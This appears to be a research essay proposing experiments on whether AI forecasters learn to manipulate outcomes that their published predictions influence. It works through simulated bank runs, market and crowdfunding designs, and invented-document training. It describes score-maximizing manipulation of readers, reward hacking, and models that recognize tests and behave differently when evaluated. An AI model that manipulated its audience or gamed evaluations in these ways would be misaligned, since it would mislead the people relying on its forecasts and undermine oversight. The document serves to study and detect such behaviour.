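To compare models across different worlds, the researchers need a common measure. One option is the captured gain, the share of the available benefit from influence that a forecast obtains:

captured gain = (L_honest − L(p)) / (L_honest − L_best).

L(p) is the expected Brier loss from announcing p, L_honest is the loss of the best-scoring accurate forecast, and L_best is the lowest expected loss of any forecast. For the bank, L_honest is 0.090 and L_best is 0.054.

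| Announced chance of a run | True chance once announced | Expected Brier loss | Captured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | −4.2 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | 1 |

Because the researchers know f, they can calculate these losses exactly, and luck in the outcomes can't distort the measure.

Random errors in the forecasts can still distort the captured gain. Suppose a small honest model aims for 10% but announces 5% half the time and 15% the other half. Its captured gain is 0.30 for the low forecast and −0.55 for the high one, an average of about −0.12. A larger honest model that always announces 10% has a captured gain of 0. A rise from below zero to zero therefore indicates better accuracy, and only values reliably above zero suggest manipulation.

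Ordinary overconfidence can also produce such values. A model that rounds 90% up to 95% captures 62% of the gain without considering its influence. To rule out overconfidence, the researchers could use pairs of worlds with the same accurate forecast but opposite reactions. Suppose 70% is accurate in both worlds, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the event's probability by four points in the first world and lowers it by four in the second. The score-maximizing forecast is 100% in the first world and about 66% in the second. An overconfident model that forecasts 75% in both has a captured gain of 0.25 in the first and −3.5 in the second, whereas a score maximizer has 1 in both.

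### What each position predicts

The table compares two views. The first is that a capable enough forecaster exploits its readers regardless of what its training rewarded. The second is that it does so only if its training rewarded influence.

| Training | If capability is enough | If training must reward influence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients, settled outcomes | Captured gain rises toward 1 once models can represent their readers | Stays near 0 |
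| Policy gradients, settled outcomes | Rises in the same way | Stays near 0 |
| Ordinary gradients, outcomes after publication | May rise at first, but training pushes it back | Stays near 0 |
| Policy gradients, outcomes after publication | Rises toward 1 | Rises, to 0.33 with a narrow search and toward 1 with a wide one |

Under both views, policy gradients should produce manipulation when they use outcomes that followed publication, so that combination mainly checks that the experiment works. The two combinations with settled outcomes separate the views best. When ordinary gradients use outcomes that followed publication, training corrects a model that announces 100%, because only 94.6% of those banks fail. The model would settle at 90%, where its captured gain is zero. To look for a subtler preference in this combination, the researchers could use a world whose accurate forecasts have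 different scores and check whether larger models reach the better-scoring forecast more often than their starting points would explain.

If Bengio and colleagues are right about the effect of more compute, the scatter around zero should shrink as models grow. Their argument about rare dangerous predictors assumes a randomly initialized network, so a fair test would include models trained from scratch as well as language models. Another experiment could take two copies of a language model, give only one of them reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and then train both on settled outcomes. If only the copy trained on coding manipulated its readers, the likely cause would be a habit of score-seeking carried over from that training.

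Each setup would need several runs, because Deng and colleagues found that runs of the same training recipe began reward hacking at quite different times. Their runs, on fairly small models, took about 28 GPU hours each on average. Testing four combinations at five model sizes, with ten runs of each, would take 200 runs, and the larger models would need far more GPU hours per run.

Suppose the experiment uses five models, from 0.5 to 128 billion parameters, each four times the size of the one before, and the captured gain varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average of ten runs per model has a standard error of about 0.06, and the trend across the models has a standard error of 0.02 per fourfold increase in size. The experiment could then detect a rise of 0.04 per fourfold increase, or 0.16 from the smallest model to the largest, at two standard errors.

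### Adapting the market experiments

Economists have already run experiments with language models as forecasters whose predictions affect the outcome. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, from 7 billion parameters up to large commercial systems. In each simulated market, six copies of a model predicted an asset's price for 50 rounds. Higher predictions raised the price, and each copy earned more the closer its prediction was to the actual price. The asset's dividends and the interest rate implied a value of 60.

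Three models predicted 60 or very close to it. Seven others produced no bubbles, but most of their copies made biased forecasts. The remaining five produced bubbles in which the price rose above 300, and four of them did so every time. Saxena and colleagues attribute the bubbles to a middling level of capability, high enough to extrapolate a trend aggressively but too low to settle on the asset's value. A researcher who compared only weak and middling models might have concluded that bubbles grow with capability, and one who compared only middling and strong models might have concluded the opposite. An experiment on forecasters could mislead in the same way if it covers too narrow a range of capability.

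The experiment can't distinguish an honest forecaster from a score maximizer. If all six copies predict 60, the price is 60 and every copy earns the maximum, so either kind of forecaster could give that answer. The experiment does provide some evidence about ability. When Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini 3 Flash agent in a market with five trend-following agents, it began predicting what the others would predict. It earned 535.5 per round on average, while GPT-5 Mini earned 320.1 in the same position.

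An experiment could borrow the market design from *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made forecasts in two kinds of market, one where higher forecasts raised the price and one where they lowered it. The models were told which kind they were in, and the equilibrium price was 60 in both.

A small change would make such markets a test of manipulation. Suppose there is one forecaster, scored by squared error, and the price on average lands halfway between 60 and its forecast. Random variation adds a variance of 25 when the forecast is 60, and each point above 60 reduces the variance by 2.5, until it reaches zero at 70. An honest forecast of 60 has an expected squared error of 25. A forecast of 65 has the lowest expected squared error, 6.25 + 12.5 = 18.75, even though it is 2.5 too high on average. In a reversed market,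 where forecasts below 60 reduce the variance instead, the forecast with the lowest expected error would be 55, while an honest forecaster would still announce 60.

### Describing the audience in the prompt

Hudson lists generalization from historical data as one way manipulation could arise, and researchers could test this without building a reactive training environment. They would train models only on resolved questions, then give them a prompt that describes the bank and lists the chance of a run after each figure the newspaper might print. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests forecasting agents by replaying past events, could supply the training questions. Because the prompt lists the chances of a run, a model could find the score-maximizing forecast without knowing anything about depositors.

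The model would still have to understand the list, so researchers should ask it in separate conversations what would happen after a given announcement and which announcement would score best. These conversations need to be separate because the questions could suggest the strategy. If the model announces 10% but can't answer the questions, its forecast is not evidence of honesty. If it correctly identifies 100% as the best-scoring announcement and still announces 10%, the result is much more informative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly measures how effective a model's manipulation is separately from how readily the model manipulates, in experiments with human participants.

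Instructions could also determine the answer. *FutureSim* tells agents to aim for accurate and calibrated predictions and explains how they will be scored. For the bank, accuracy and a high score conflict, because 100% scores best but isn't accurate. Researchers could compare prompts that ask only for a probability, ask for accuracy, or explain the scoring. If a model announces 100% only when told to maximize its score, it may just be following instructions.

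A model might also predict disaster because it has read stories about manipulative oracles. To check for this, the researchers could add a mirror-image bank, where the chance of a run after a forecast of p is 1 − f(1 − p). Its accurate forecasts are 10%, 40% and 90%, but the best-scoring forecast is 0%, after which the chance of a run is 5.4%.

| What drives the forecast | Original bank | Mirror-image bank |
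|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting | 10%, 60% or 90% | 10%, 40% or 90% |
| Maximizing the score | 100% | 0% |
| Imitating an oracle that predicts disaster | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Wanting the bank to survive | Below 1% | 0% |

Only a score maximizer would move from 100% to 0%, so using both banks also separates score-seeking from a preference about the world, which either bank alone might not do.

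The hardest problem is that a capable model may recognize the test. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between graders' and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code that users wanted. A model might similarly announce 10% because it expects the researchers to check for manipulation. Mixing a few bank questions in with thousands of ordinary ones would make the model less likely to recognize the test, but a prompt that states how readers will react to each figure is inherently suspicious.

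### Changing what the model believes about its score

Training on invented documents, as in the o3 experiments, could change a forecaster's beliefs about how it is scored without mentioning scoring in the prompt. One copy of the model would be trained on documents in which its grader scores forecasts on what happens after publication, while the newspaper wants the probability that would hold if nobody saw the forecast. In the other copy's documents, the grader would score forecasts against that probability, and the newspaper would want forecasts that are accurate once published. Both copies would then answer the same questions about banks, such as one where the chance of a run is 20% if the newspaper prints nothing.

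| Disposition | Grader scores what happens after publication | Grader scores what would happen without publication |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes its score | 100% | 20% |
| Gives the grader an accurate forecast | 10%, 60% or 90% | 20% |
| Gives the newspaper what it wants | 20% | 10%, 60% or 90% |

This experiment would distinguish two kinds of forecaster that an experiment on coding style would not. Both respond to what the grader measures, but only the one that moves its forecast to 100% uses its influence on the outcome to improve its score.

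The documents could bias the result. Højmark and colleagues described what graders and others preferred but never how AI models responded, because a model might copy the behaviour it read about. They also found that reading about honesty in either set of documents made their early o3 checkpoint break its promise less often. Researchers running the new experiment should therefore compare the two copies with each other, not with the original model. They should also check that each copy recalls the documents when it makes forecasts, because models in the earlier study sometimes answered direct questions correctly but didn't mention the same facts while working on a task.

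Before testing ordinary forecasters, the researchers could train one model to report honestly and another to maximize its score. If the method couldn't distinguish them, its results on other models would mean little. Højmark and colleagues ran a similar check with models trained to please different authorities.

### Withholding forecasts at random

A field trial would show how forecasts affect real people. A crowdfunding site would be a safer setting than a bank, and it has many similar projects that each reach or miss their target within weeks. The site would ask an AI system for the chance that each project succeeds, then show the forecast on a random half of the project pages. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar experiment on online search, which used a browser extension to measure how a result's position affects clicks.

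Suppose each project would have a 60% chance of success without a forecast, and a published forecast moves that chance 40% of the way toward the announced figure. An honest forecaster announces 60% and changes nothing. A score maximizer announces 80%, which raises the true chance to 68%. The number of projects the trial would need in each group to detect this difference is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 0.08² ≈ 560.

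The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The trial would need about 1,120 projects in total. If readers reacted half as strongly, the score maximizer would announce 63.3% and raise the true chance to only 60.7%, so the trial would need about 84,000 projects in each group.

Large platforms can measure effects about this small. *Performative Power* (2022) cites an observational study of search advertising in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.48 percentage points to a click rate of 2.3%. By the same calculation, detecting that effect would take about 17,000 impressions in each group.

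Projects that share backers could distort the comparison. Suppose displaying forecasts drew money away from projects without them, so that 64% of projects with forecasts succeeded and only 56% of the others did. The trial would find an eight-point difference even if the total number of successes hadn't changed. The site could reduce this problem by showing or hiding forecasts for a whole category of projects at once. But outcomes within a category tend to be correlated, so the trial would need more projects. With 20 projects per category and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, it would need about 1,090 projects in each group instead of 560.

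A forecaster that mistakenly believed every project had an 80% chance would produce the same eight-point rise as a score maximizer. To distinguish them, the site could make the random draw before the forecast and truthfully tell the system whether anyone will see its answer. The mistaken forecaster would predict 80% either way, but the score maximizer would predict 60% when the forecast stays hidden and 80% when it becomes public.

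Comparing forecasts also takes much less data than comparing outcomes. If forecasts for similar projects have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 320 in each group would be enough to detect the move from 60% to 63.3%, while detecting its effect on success rates would take 84,000 projects. The outcomes are still necessary because an honest forecaster may also have good reason to change its answer. In the bank example, it would give 20% if nobody would see the forecast and might give 10% if the newspaper would print it. Its public forecasts would match what happened afterwards, while the score maximizer's 80% forecasts would come true only 68% of the time.

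### What a null result would mean

Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to act on an incentive because it has too little capacity or training, or by chance, even when its training procedure would eventually lead it to do so. If no model manipulated the simulated bank even when policy gradients rewarded it for influence, the most likely explanation would be that the training was too short or the models too weak. The results for the other three combinations would then provide little evidence about honesty.

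A null result would mean much more if the rewarded models learned to manipulate while models trained on settled outcomes showed almost no manipulation at any size. If the larger models in the second group could also identify the best-scoring forecast, this would be good evidence against the claim that general reasoning is enough to produce manipulation. The evidence would apply only to models with a similar training history and no larger than the largest tested.

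The number of answers also limits the conclusion. If a model never announces a forecast above 95% in 300 independent conversations about the bank, the researchers can be 95% confident that it does so less than about 1% of the time. A service that answered a million such questions a day could still publish up to about 10,000 of those forecasts.

If the two copies in the experiment with invented documents gave the same forecasts, they might not have absorbed what they read. In the field trial, equal success rates could mean either that the forecaster was honest or that backers ignored the forecasts. The site could tell these apart by showing random forecasts on a small share of pages, with a notice that some forecasts are random. If those didn't change the success rate either, the trial would have tested the forecaster on an audience it couldn't influence.
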